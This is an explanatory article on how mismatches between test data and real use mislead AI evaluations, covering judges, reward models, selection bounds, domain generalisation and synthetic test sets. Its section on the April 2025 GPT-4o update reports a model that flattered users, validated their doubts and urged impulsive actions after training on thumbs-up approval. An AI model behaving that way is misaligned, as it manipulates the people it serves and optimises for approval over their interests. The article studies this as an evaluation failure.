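# Judging AI systems with reference data that differ from real use

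## What reference data are and how they can differ from real use

Reference data are the questions, answers and labels that people use to score an AI system. A typical set holds a few hundred or a few thousand test questions, each with a correct answer or a marking scheme. An evaluator runs the system on every question, marks the outputs and averages the marks. Buyers use that average to compare models, and developers use it to track a model's progress during training. Safety teams do much the same with prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour, counting how often it occurs.

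Strictly, the average describes only how the system did on those questions. Most people who read it want to know how the system will do for its users, whose requests come from a different population of cases. In statistics, a distribution is a population together with how common each kind of case is within it. Q is the reference distribution, from which the reference data came, and P is the deployment distribution, which contains the cases the system handles in real use. A candidate is one of the models, prompts or configurations that somebody has to choose between.

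The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour afterwards. In one medical example, models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

Adding more questions to a test does not close this gap. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. More questions give a better estimate of generalized accuracy, but "similar" here means similar to the benchmark. Both quantities therefore concern Q, and a very precise estimate of either can still be a poor guide to P.

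### Judges, trusted labels and reward models

A short program can mark a multiple-choice test, but not a letter of complaint or a piece of medical advice. For such outputs, human experts are the gold standard, according to *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), but they are prohibitively expensive and slow. Evaluators therefore often use a judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, usually with written instructions or a scoring guide in its prompt. The judge should approximate the trusted label, an expensive verdict that usually comes from a human expert or from a real outcome, such as whether the code ran or the patient recovered.

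*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge's mistakes with two numbers borrowed from medicine. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge marks correct, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it marks incorrect. Estimating either number requires a calibration set, which is a set of answers that have both the judge's verdict and a trusted label. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Most of the difficulty is in making the sample representative.

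A reward model is a close relative of the judge. It learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers use its score to train or select other models. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out, its training data are usually pairs: one prompt, two answers, one of them chosen and the other rejected. The reward model gives each answer a single number *r*, and a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns two such numbers into a probability:

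probability that answer 1 wins = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

If a reward model gives two responses equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so a single score means nothing on its own. An error in a reward model also has wider effects than an error in a published test score, because training pushes the next model towards whatever the reward model overrates.

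### Why the data come from elsewhere

Privacy is the first obstacle to the obvious remedy, which is to sample the reference data from P. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays old conversations with a new model. Although OpenAI holds those conversations, it used only traffic from users who allow it, with identifying details removed. Outside auditors have less access. They can use public collections such as WildChat, which contains about a million queries from people who agreed to share their data in return for free use of OpenAI's models. Those people may not resemble a bank's customers or a hospital's staff.

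Rare behaviours are also hard to measure. In its experiments, OpenAI could not expect to measure behaviours that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. A random sample of ordinary traffic might contain no rare failures at all, so evaluators who care about them reasonably pick or write prompts that they expect to cause trouble. But the test then no longer shows how common the failure is.

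Expert labelling is expensive, so labelled sets tend to be small and reused for a long time. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, an evaluator may need around 200 human-labelled answers to narrow the uncertainty in a corrected score to a range ten percentage points wide. Teams collect these labels in advance and keep them fixed, while new batches of answers to grade keep arriving.

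A new system has no users yet, so the best available stand-in is its predecessor's traffic, which may not match how people use a more capable model or a product with new tools. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows that this problem is more than a delay in collecting data. In Li's hypothetical case, two models each receive 100 requests for a routine email, and each produces 90 usable drafts. One model's drafts are mostly generic, and the other's are mostly excellent. Users who receive an excellent draft come back with a difficult request, while users who receive a generic one come back with another routine request. In the second round, the generic model gets 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, while the better model gets 10 routine and 80 difficult. Each model therefore produces its own P, and no single set of questions collected beforehand can match both.

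### Inputs, answers and labels

Reference data can differ from real use in their inputs, the answers being assessed, or their labels. These differences are largely independent, so each is worth checking separately.

The most obvious way reference data can differ from real use is in the inputs. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) reports on a university assistant with 1,851 generated test questions. Its developers also collected 322 questions from students, and 157 of those had no supporting document in the assistant's collection. Real inputs can mislead too, if they come from the wrong people or the wrong year. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared groups of WildChat prompts using MAUVE, a measure of overlap between two bodies of text. Values nearer 0 mean a larger difference. The average was 0.54 for prompts from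 different periods and 0.05 for prompts from different regions, even though the regional prompts were all in English.

When the system under test is itself a grader, such as a judge or reward model, it matters which model wrote the answers, because they are part of the grader's input. In RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, about 70% of the 1,865 prompts come from real use, but the answers come from 20 existing models or from human writers. A developer who trains a new model will apply the reward model to that new model's answers, which are called on-policy because the model now under evaluation or training produced them. The source of the answers also matters in training pairs. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the rejected answer may come from the current model, an earlier version of it, a deliberately adversarial generator or a person, and the choice determines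 which distinctions a reward model can learn. Judges also recognise and favour text they generated themselves. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) recounts this finding from earlier work, along with a later refinement that the preference seems to depend on how familiar the text is to the judge, and not only on whether a model of the same family wrote it. An error rate measured on one model's answers may therefore not carry over to another's.

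Labels can be wrong even when everything else stays the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) changed the AI judge on four datasets but kept the answers the same. Newer or larger judges did not reliably grade better. Among Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion gave a robust gain over the next smaller size. Human labels also vary, and how well judges agree with people depends on the task and on how expert the people are. Agreement with lay raters about health advice may therefore not show that a judge is suitable for a hospital.

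### Covariate shift, prevalence shift and a changed relation

Three terms describe what kind of difference exists between Q and P. They matter because each allows a different repair.

Covariate shift means that the mix of inputs changes while everything that follows from a given input stays the same. ("Covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable.) For example, a travel assistant's test set might consist of full sentences, while its users type three words on a phone. If the evaluator knows both mixes, reweighting the test questions can in principle correct the score.

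Prevalence shift means that correct answers or failures become more or less common while the judge's error rates stay the same. For example, half the answers might be wrong in the calibration set but only one in ten in the product. If half of all answers are correct, the earlier judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity passes 0.9 × 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 60% of them. If nine in ten are correct, it passes 0.9 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 84%. The judge therefore overstates accuracy by ten percentage points in the first case and understates it by six in the second. Its errors cancel out only when 75% of answers are correct.

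The relation between answer and label has changed when the same answer to the same question should now get a different label. For example, "refunds take 30 days" was right when staff wrote the labels, but the company has since changed to 14 days. Reweighting the old data doesn't help, because the old labels are now wrong.

These ideas are older than language models. Ransohoff and Feinstein, in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978), warned that a medical test can look falsely accurate unless the study includes a broad enough range of sick and healthy patients. They attributed the early optimism and later disappointment over two tests, carcinoembryonic antigen and nitro-blue tetrazolium, to such errors. Later writers named the problem spectrum bias. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening,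 and diagnosis* (2016), describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection that has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity when the study compares patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. If 10% of patients have the infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the clinic figures, but 50% using the population figures. Medical researchers also distinguish problems with the choice of patients from problems with the labels. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, list "imperfect gold standard bias" separately from spectrum bias. Covariate shift comes from statistics, where Hidetoshi Shimodaira treated it in 2000 as a problem of fitting a model to one population of inputs and predicting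 on another. Shimodaira proposed weighting each training case by how common its kind is in the target population relative to the training population.

The medical work also casts doubt on pure prevalence shift. Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that sensitivity and specificity usually change with prevalence, because borderline cases are the easiest to misclassify and their share differs between populations. Lee and colleagues assume fixed error rates because evaluators use the same judge and prompt throughout. But that would not keep the error rates fixed if the calibration answers were blatantly wrong and the product's mistakes were subtle. It seems safer to check whether error rates are fixed than to assume they are.

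### A worked example

Suppose a company must choose between two AI systems to answer customers' questions. In its reference data, 20% of the questions are short and vague and 80% are long and complete, perhaps because staff wrote them at their desks. Real customers ask short, vague questions 80% of the time. Each system is as likely to answer a given type of question correctly in real use as in the reference data, so this is pure covariate shift.

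| Candidate | Short questions | Long questions | Reference data (20% short) | Real use (80% short) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 95% | 86% | 59% |
| B | 65% | 85% | 81% | 69% |

Candidate A's reference score is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 95 = 86. In real use it is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 95 = 59. The difference is the level error:

level error = average score under Q − average score under P

The level error is 27 points for A and 12 for B. With only two types of question, it equals the change in the mix, here 0.6, times the gap between the candidate's scores on the two types, which is 45 points for A and 20 for B. A candidate that did equally well on both types would have no level error, however wrong the mix. When a judge supplies the reference labels, the average under Q also includes the judge's mistakes, while the average under P should rest on trusted labels.

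Whether the 86% is misleading depends on what the company uses it to claim. The most demanding claim is about the absolute level of accuracy, that "the assistant answers 86% of customers correctly." The true figure is 59%, and the company can't detect this 27-point gap from the test score alone.

A claim about change over time requires less of the reference data, because a constant error in the level cancels out when two scores are compared. If an update adds three points on both types of question, the reference score and the real one both rise by three. But updates rarely affect both types equally. Suppose a new version of A scores 100% on long questions and 45% on short ones. The reference score rises from 86% to 89%, while real performance falls from 59% to 56%.

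An evaluation can also miss changes entirely when its reference data have poor coverage, meaning that they include too little of what matters in deployment. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) arrange a benchmark's questions from easy to hard and look for empty stretches. If a model improves only within a stretch that contains no questions, its score may not change. They prove that when the improvement is no wider than the largest empty stretch, no statistical test is guaranteed to detect the improvement more often than it raises false alarms, however many times the evaluator repeats the run.

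A ranking can be correct even when both candidates' level errors are large, as long as the errors are similar. Here they differ by 15 points, which turns A's five-point lead on the reference data into a ten-point deficit in real use. The reference data therefore put the candidates in the wrong order, which is a ranking error. A is the better choice whenever short questions make up less than 40% of traffic. Had the true share been 35%, A would have scored about 79% and B 78%, so the company would have picked correctly even though the reference data overstated A's score by seven points. How often mismatched data reverse a choice in practice depends on how unevenly the candidates perform.

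Showing that a failure exists places the fewest requirements on Q. The label must be correct, and a customer must be able to send the message. If a tester types "refund?" and candidate A invents a policy, the failure is real whatever share of the test consisted of such questions, but finding it doesn't show how often it would happen in real use.

Finding no failures is much weaker evidence when failures are rare, as Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model does harm on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. If 458 prompts produce no harmful response, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of ten. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run of 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, lowers the odds of the higher rate by only 23%. By the same formula, a tenfold reduction would take about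 4,600 prompts. This calculation accounts only for chance. Kaur lists a separate condition, that the test inputs represent deployment. A clean run on 4,600 long, complete questions would be little evidence of how the model responds to a customer who types "refund?".

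## How a mismatched reference changes which candidate is chosen

In the customer-service example, the two systems' level errors differed by enough to reverse the choice. A little algebra gives an upper limit on how much quality is lost by choosing the worse system in this way.

### A bound on the lost quality

Write each candidate's reference score *R* as its true quality in deployment, *D*, plus a bias, *b*:

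*R* = *D* + *b*

A candidate's bias is its level error, the difference between its score on the reference data and its score in real use. This includes the effects of the wrong mix of questions, wrong labels, a judge's mistakes and luck in a small sample. A bias that all candidates share cancels out when they are compared, so only differences in bias can change which one is chosen.

Now suppose the biases differ. Call the candidate with the highest reference score the winner, and the candidate with the highest deployment quality the best. The winner's reference score is at least as high as the best candidate's, so:

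*D*(winner) + *b*(winner) ≥ *D*(best) + *b*(best)

Rearranging gives the bound:

*D*(best) − *D*(winner) ≤ *b*(winner) − *b*(best)

The quality lost by trusting the reference data therefore equals the winner's bias minus the best candidate's bias, minus the winner's lead over that candidate on the reference data. Since the lead can't be negative, the loss is at most the difference in bias. This holds for any number of candidates and any kind of mismatch. For the two customer-service systems compared earlier, the difference in bias was 27 − 12 = 15 points and the winner led by 5, so the loss was 10.

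A buyer who has good reason to think that two candidates' biases differ by no more than four points can trust a five-point lead, even if both scores are about 30 points too high. A two-point lead wouldn't show which candidate is better. But it is hard to know how far the biases can differ. Two versions of the same model probably have similar biases. There is much less reason to expect similar biases if one developer has practised on questions like those in the test and the other hasn't.

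### What a harder search selects

The bound describes the worst case. To see what happens on average, we can consider a large pool of candidates, with reference score and deployment quality each measured in standard deviations from the pool's average. If the two have correlation *ρ* and are jointly normal (bell-shaped, with a straight-line relation between them), a candidate with reference score *x* has an expected quality of *ρx*.

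The highest of *N* independent reference scores has an expected value that statisticians have tabulated, here called *m*(*N*). It is about 1.54 for ten candidates and 2.51 for 100. It follows that:

expected quality of the winner = *ρ* · *m*(*N*)

The same argument applies to any other trait. If a trait has correlation *r* with the reference score, the winner's average level of that trait is *r* · *m*(*N*). The trait may have nothing to do with quality. For example, the graders may like long answers, or answers that flatter the person asking. The table gives the values for *ρ* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.5.

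| Candidates | *m*(*N*) | Winner's expected quality | Expected shortfall from the best candidate | Winner's expected amount of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.30 | 1.62 |

A team that tries 100 prompts instead of ten gets a better system here, but it also gets more of the trait, in the same proportion. If the candidates' answers average 300 words, with a standard deviation of 60 between candidates, the winner among ten will average about 346 words and the winner among 100 about 375, although nobody asked for longer answers. The shortfall also grows, because a larger pool contains better candidates that the team misses when it selects using the reference data.

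If *ρ* is zero, the winner is on average no better than a candidate drawn at random, but the trait still accumulates. If *ρ* is negative, searching more candidates lowers the winner's expected quality even as the team sees its reference score rise. With *ρ* = −0.3, the winner among ten has an expected quality of −0.46 and the winner among 100 has −0.75, while a random draw would average 0.

These are averages under a simple model, and real candidates are seldom independent. A hundred small variations on one prompt behave more like a handful of candidates. The correlation also depends on the pool as well as on the test. If biases are unrelated to quality, then

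*ρ* = *s*(*D*) / √(*s*(*D*)² + *s*(*b*)²)

where *s* is the standard deviation across candidates. Suppose biases vary by five points. In a pool of weak and strong models whose true quality varies by 20 points, *ρ* is 0.97. Among finalists whose quality varies by three points, it is 0.51. A test can therefore sort a mixed field almost perfectly and still be a poor guide to the last choice, which is usually the one a buyer cares about.

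### Reworded and translated questions

Rewording the questions changes scores much more than it changes rankings. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, leaving the answer options unchanged. They gave every version to 34 models and built 1,000 alternative tests by picking a version of each question at random. On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 school and professional subjects, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original wording than on the typical reworded test, five did about equally well, and one did worse.

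Rewording hardly changed the order of the models. Lunardi and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so roughly 95% or more of pairs kept their order. This is strong evidence about rewording, but agreement was easy to get because the models' average accuracy ranged from 24%, about what guessing would achieve, to 87%. The larger models that scored higher also changed their answers less often between wordings (a correlation of 0.79), so rewording probably did little to help weaker models overtake stronger ones.

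Translation is a harder test, because a translated question keeps the subject matter of the original. A Swedish version of MMLU still asks what its English-language authors thought worth knowing. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, gave 29 models machine-translated MMLU questions and also tests written in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian or Lithuanian. The seven comparisons gave very different results:

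| Native-language test | Kendall's tau with translated MMLU | Top five models in common |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 5 |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 5 |
| Lithuanian exam questions (INCLUDE) | 0.87 | 5 |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4 |
| Danish citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 | 3 |
| Estonian exam questions (INCLUDE) | 0.72 | 3 |
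| Facts about Swedish people and events | 0.51 | 3 |

A tau of 0.51 means that the two rankings disagree on the order of about one pair of models in four. A buyer cares more about the top of the ranking than about tau, and the top can change even when tau is high. Two of the five best models on the Danish exams were not among the five best on the translation.

Translated and native scores can also agree closely because large, capable models tend to do well on any test. Thellmann and colleagues therefore predicted each native score from the model's size and its reading comprehension in the language, then tested whether adding the translated score improved the prediction. It did so robustly in four comparisons. For the Danish exams and the smaller Estonian set, the improvement did not hold in every check, such as leaving out one family of models. For the Swedish facts, the translated score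 did not significantly improve the prediction (*p* = 0.24).

Local content alone doesn't explain this pattern. The researchers' automatic labelling classed 95% of the Danish questions and 98% of the Swedish facts as culturally specific, yet the rankings agreed much better for the Danish questions. The Swedish facts test was the only one in which models had to write an answer instead of choosing one, so either its content or its format could explain the weaker agreement. The smaller Estonian set has only 224 questions, so chance may have lowered its figure.

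### Related skills and new tasks

People often use a benchmark to stand in for a skill. For example, a model that does well on questions about everyday physical and social situations should presumably also be good at understanding what a speaker implies. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested this assumption in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* with 23 open-weight models from six families. They compared the models' results on four well-known commonsense benchmarks, and a revised version of each, with their results on eight tasks that require unstated knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or tracking a character's false belief.

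The average overlap between the top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task never exceeded 0.25. Overlap is the number of models on both lists divided by the number on either, so one shared model gives 0.2 and two give 0.5. Models moved an average of six places between the benchmark and task rankings, compared with about 7.7 if the task order had been random.

A few correlations were much stronger than that average. Scores on WinoGrande, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with scores on the false-belief task. Benchmarks also predicted results on TRIP, a task about the physical consequences of actions. But for implicature, meaning what a sentence suggests without stating it, several correlations were significantly negative under one of the two scoring rules. Under that rule, a team that chose a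 model for implicature by its commonsense score would have done worse than by choosing at random.

Matching benchmarks to tasks by topic did not help. Social benchmarks did not reliably predict social tasks better than other benchmarks did, and across all the topics, matched pairs had weaker correlations than mismatched ones. Cleaning up the benchmarks did not help either, and three of the four revisions ranked the models much as the originals had. The exception, a paraphrased WinoGrande called WinoWhat, had a correlation of only 0.35 with the false-belief task. This exception is also a reason not to read too much into the paraphrase study, which left out WinoGrande because it offers only two answer options.

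Some of the disorder is surely noise, since one task had only 31 examples and another had 60. With 31 examples, the score of a model that is right half the time has a standard error of nine percentage points, which is enough to reorder many models with similar scores. The eight tasks are also small benchmarks, so they show how poorly one test can predict another but give only indirect evidence of how well a test predicts real use.

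A competition for AI agents produced an even weaker link, on even less data. Agents are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which agents handled maintenance problems for industrial equipment, and every team had to use the same underlying model. Teams could submit repeatedly and see their scores on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden scenarios with new types of equipment.

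The public scores failed in opposite ways in the two tracks. In the planning track, where teams improved the instructions for drawing up a plan, the average score fell by 11.3 points on the hidden scenarios, but the rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 across 20 teams. In the execution track, where teams improved how the agent carried out a given plan, the average fell by only 1.4 points, but the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams. An organiser who compared only the averages would have concluded that the public scores were more trustworthy in the execution track.

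The team that led on the public execution scenarios dropped from 72.7 there to 45.5 on the hidden ones, while two other teams rose from 45.5 to 63.6. The official formula weighted public scores twice as heavily as hidden ones, so it still placed the public leader about 11 points ahead of both on that track.

Public execution scores may still be informative, because the test was too small to measure the correlation precisely. With 11 scenarios, each one counts for about nine points, and the 13 teams had only five different public scores. The score of a team that succeeds half the time has a standard error of 15 points. In a follow-up paper, *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) put the 95% interval for the correlation at about −0.64 to +0.45 and call the result "suggestive only". They still count it as partial support for their proposal to rank agents by how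 well their standing carries over to new tasks, which seems generous. The planning result is firmer, though its drop in average score may be partly due to selection, since each team entered its best public attempt and some of that success would have been luck.

### Why some rankings transfer

The spread of the candidates explains part of the difference between these studies. Paraphrasing produced modest biases in a pool where the models were far apart. But the commonsense study also had a wide pool, with models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, so spread can't be the whole explanation, and the kind of mismatch also matters. A reworded question needs the same knowledge as the original, so a model that has it usually keeps its advantage. A question about Swedish celebrities or an unfamiliar pump tests something the reference data may barely cover, and models of similar general strength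 can differ a lot on it.

Sometimes the reference data contain the relevant information, but the average gives it too little weight. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) starts with results for more than 4,000 models on about 21,000 questions and compares the ordinary average score with a ranking by helpfulness. The rank correlation was 0.33 for models with at least 30 billion parameters and 0.15 for those with at least 70 billion. The margins of error overlap, but one would expect the correlation to fall as the pool becomes narrower.

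The researchers then used smaller models' results to fit a weight for each question, so that the weighted scores reproduced the helpfulness ranking. On the largest models, which were not used to set the weights, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.71. So the old questions could rank the new models quite well once the useful questions counted for more. But with a different measure of helpfulness, the correlation rose only from 0.04 to 0.33. Both measures came from reward models, not people, and used answers to a single benchmark, so it is uncertain whether the method's rankings would match real users' preferences. The method also needed results from around 1,000 models unless the models were chosen unusually well.

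### Validation data in domain generalisation

Image recognition researchers encountered this problem before language models became common. In the field of domain generalisation, they train a classifier on data from several sources, or domains, and hope that it will work on a source absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. They train many versions and keep the one that does best on a validation set, the reference data used to choose between them.

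*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that researchers in the field chose their models in different ways and often did not report how. Some may have used data from the domain that was supposed to be unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test bed, DomainBed, and compared nine training methods on seven datasets with three ways of choosing a model, which required 45,900 neural networks.

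The clearest result came from Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to say whether a digit is in the range 0–4 or 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that relies on shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and only 10% in a third. When the third domain is held out for testing, the classifier trains on data where colour predicts the label better than shape does, but this relationship between colour and label is reversed in the test data.

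A colour-based classifier scores about 85% on validation data from the two training domains, and a shape-based one scores 75%. In the third domain, the colour-based classifier scores 10% and the shape-based one still scores 75%. In terms of the bound, the bias is 75 points for colour and zero for shape. Choosing the colour-based classifier for its ten-point validation lead therefore loses 65 points of accuracy in the third domain, which is the 75-point bias minus the lead.

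DomainBed's results for the third domain look much like this. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the training data. Invariant risk minimisation trains the model to use features that support the same classifier in every training domain, which is meant to stop it from relying on clues like colour.

| Source of the validation data | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
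|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| The third domain itself | 30.0% | 65.2% |

The search covered 20 random settings for each method, and some evidently gave a good classifier. Choosing settings with validation data from the training domains missed those classifiers and hid the difference between the methods. Someone using the first row would conclude that invariant risk minimisation was useless, and someone using the last row would conclude that it more than doubled accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard the last row as a fair benchmark, because it requires data that the method is not supposed to have. They recommend that anyone proposing a training method also specify how to choose its settings.

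Colored MNIST is an extreme case. Across all seven datasets, validating on the target domain instead of the training domains raised average accuracy from 67.0% to 68.9% for ordinary training and from 66.0% to 69.2% for invariant risk minimisation. In the other datasets, the style or source of the images changes but the link between image and label mostly stays the same, so choosing a model on the training domains reduces accuracy much less.

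Later work tried to find better validation data without using the target domain. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, tested eight methods on intensive-care records and chest X-rays from several sites. In one approach, they set aside a whole domain for validation. When they added an artificial shortcut, they set its strength in that domain between its strengths in training and testing. The specialised methods still did not consistently beat ordinary training on the X-rays, and on the intensive-care records they did slightly better only when the shortcut was strong.

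Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, changed the validation set itself. They first trained a network to pick up features that reveal which domain an image came from, such as colour. They then paired each validation image with one that had similar features but the opposite label, so that a model relying on colour would no longer score well. The method reached 69.7% accuracy in the third domain without using any data from it, close to the ceiling of 75%. They also balanced the training data in this way, so the result can't be attributed to the validation set alone. The method also needs training domains in which the misleading feature varies, because otherwise the network can't learn to detect it.

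### When the two accuracies move in opposite directions

Across many datasets and kinds of model, researchers have found that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data rise together, a pattern they call "accuracy on the line". Colored MNIST could therefore seem like a rare exception. If this pattern always held, *ρ* would always be positive, and choosing the candidate with the highest reference score would at least do no harm.

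Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, looked for conditions that break the pattern. They trained more than 400 models, with different architectures and settings, on satellite images in which the geographic region gave a misleading clue to the label. With clean labels, models that fitted the training data perfectly showed the usual positive relation. When the researchers corrupted labels with probability one half, models that fitted even the wrong labels perfectly had lower accuracy on the new data the higher their accuracy on the familiar data. The same reversal appeared in a version of Colored MNIST once label noise was high enough.

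To memorise a wrong label, a model has to rely on irrelevant details, because the relevant features point to the right one. This does little harm on similar data, but it can lower accuracy in a new setting, where those details change. More training data can make this worse, since a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with a simple linear model, a larger dataset raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on data from the new setting when labels were noisy.

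Sanyal and colleagues also prove a result for linear classifiers. Let *k* be the number of irrelevant features that the classifier uses, with weights between *τ* and *M* in size. Let *γ* measure how strongly the change of setting pushes against those weights, *σ* how variable the change is, and *C* the largest score that the classifier gives to any case it puts in the positive class. If *C* is no more than *τγk*, the change pushes such a case to the wrong side with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

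Γ = *k*(*τγ* − *C*/*k*)² / (2*σ*²*M*²)

Γ grows with *k* when everything else is fixed, so a classifier that relies on enough irrelevant features will get nearly all these cases wrong, however well it did before.

The reversal required both the misleading clue and the memorised noise. When the researchers kept models from fitting every wrong label, by stopping training early or using smaller or more constrained models, the relation stayed positive, though weaker than with clean labels. Because the experiments used artificial noise at a very high rate, they show that *ρ* can be negative for an identifiable reason, but not that this is common.

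### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

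OpenAI was choosing between two candidates, the update and the version already in use. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, says OpenAI had evidence from capability tests, safety tests, hands-on checks by experts, and A/B tests, which tried the updated model on a small set of real users and recorded how long they used it and how they rated its answers. The offline tests, run without live users, generally looked good, and the users in the A/B tests seemed to like the updated model.

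The user ratings had mismatched labels. The inputs were real requests, about as close to deployment as a test can get. But a thumbs-up records how a person feels about an answer at that moment, while OpenAI also needed to know whether the answer was honest and good for the person. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. Flattery therefore had a positive *r*, and the update was more flattering than the version it replaced.

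In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explains that the update also added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which weakened the main reward signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check". The A/B tests were therefore a poor independent check, because they measured much the same kind of approval that the training had encouraged. Testing with more users would have made the results more precise but left this bias in place.

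OpenAI had no direct measure of sycophancy. Its offline tests "weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophantic behavior", according to a company statement quoted in techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*. OpenAI also didn't explicitly tell its hands-on testers to look for it, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for some time. Reweighting the existing results could not have fixed this gap in coverage.

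Some expert testers correctly felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when it collects and uses feedback. That would bring the ratings closer to what they are supposed to measure. But users who still enjoy flattery after months of it would rate a sycophantic model highly, so OpenAI would also need to test for sycophancy directly.

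## Test questions written by language models

A company testing a new assistant before launch often has plenty of documents but no users. It can cheaply get hundreds of test questions by having a language model write them from the documents. These synthetic test sets are common for retrieval-augmented systems, which search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and have a language model write an answer from them.

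### How a synthetic test set is made

Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, used a simple version of the usual procedure. For most of their tests, they drew 20 documents at random from a collection and had GPT-4o write five questions that each document could answer, along with the answers. This produced 100 questions, each with a reference answer and a known source document, so an evaluator can automatically check both the search results and the final answer.

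Each step in generating the questions makes them less like those of real users. Drawing documents at random gives an obscure page as many questions as a popular one, but real users often ask about the same few things. A model given a document tends to write a complete, specific question that reuses the document's wording, while real users often type very little. And because the model starts from a document that contains the answer, every question can be answered from the documents, whereas real users often want information that isn't in them.

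A model may also use terms that a person would learn only by searching. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, compared 77,004 model-written search queries with about 10,800 human ones on the same 100 topics. The human writers saw only a short description of what the searcher wanted. In one description, a friend is worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A person might search for the symptoms of mad cow disease in humans. One model's query mentioned prion disease and Creutzfeldt-Jakob, terms that were not in the description or in any human query.

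About 7% of the meaningful terms in the models' queries were prominent in relevant documents but absent from both the description and the human queries. This automatic count is probably too high, since human annotators thought that only 45.5% of a sample of these terms would require research. Telling the models to avoid unsupported terms reduced the share of queries with at least one such term from 33.5% to 20.7%. Generating extra queries and discarding those that contained such terms removed 99% of the terms. But that filter needs human queries for comparison, and a team that already had them would have less need for synthetic ones.

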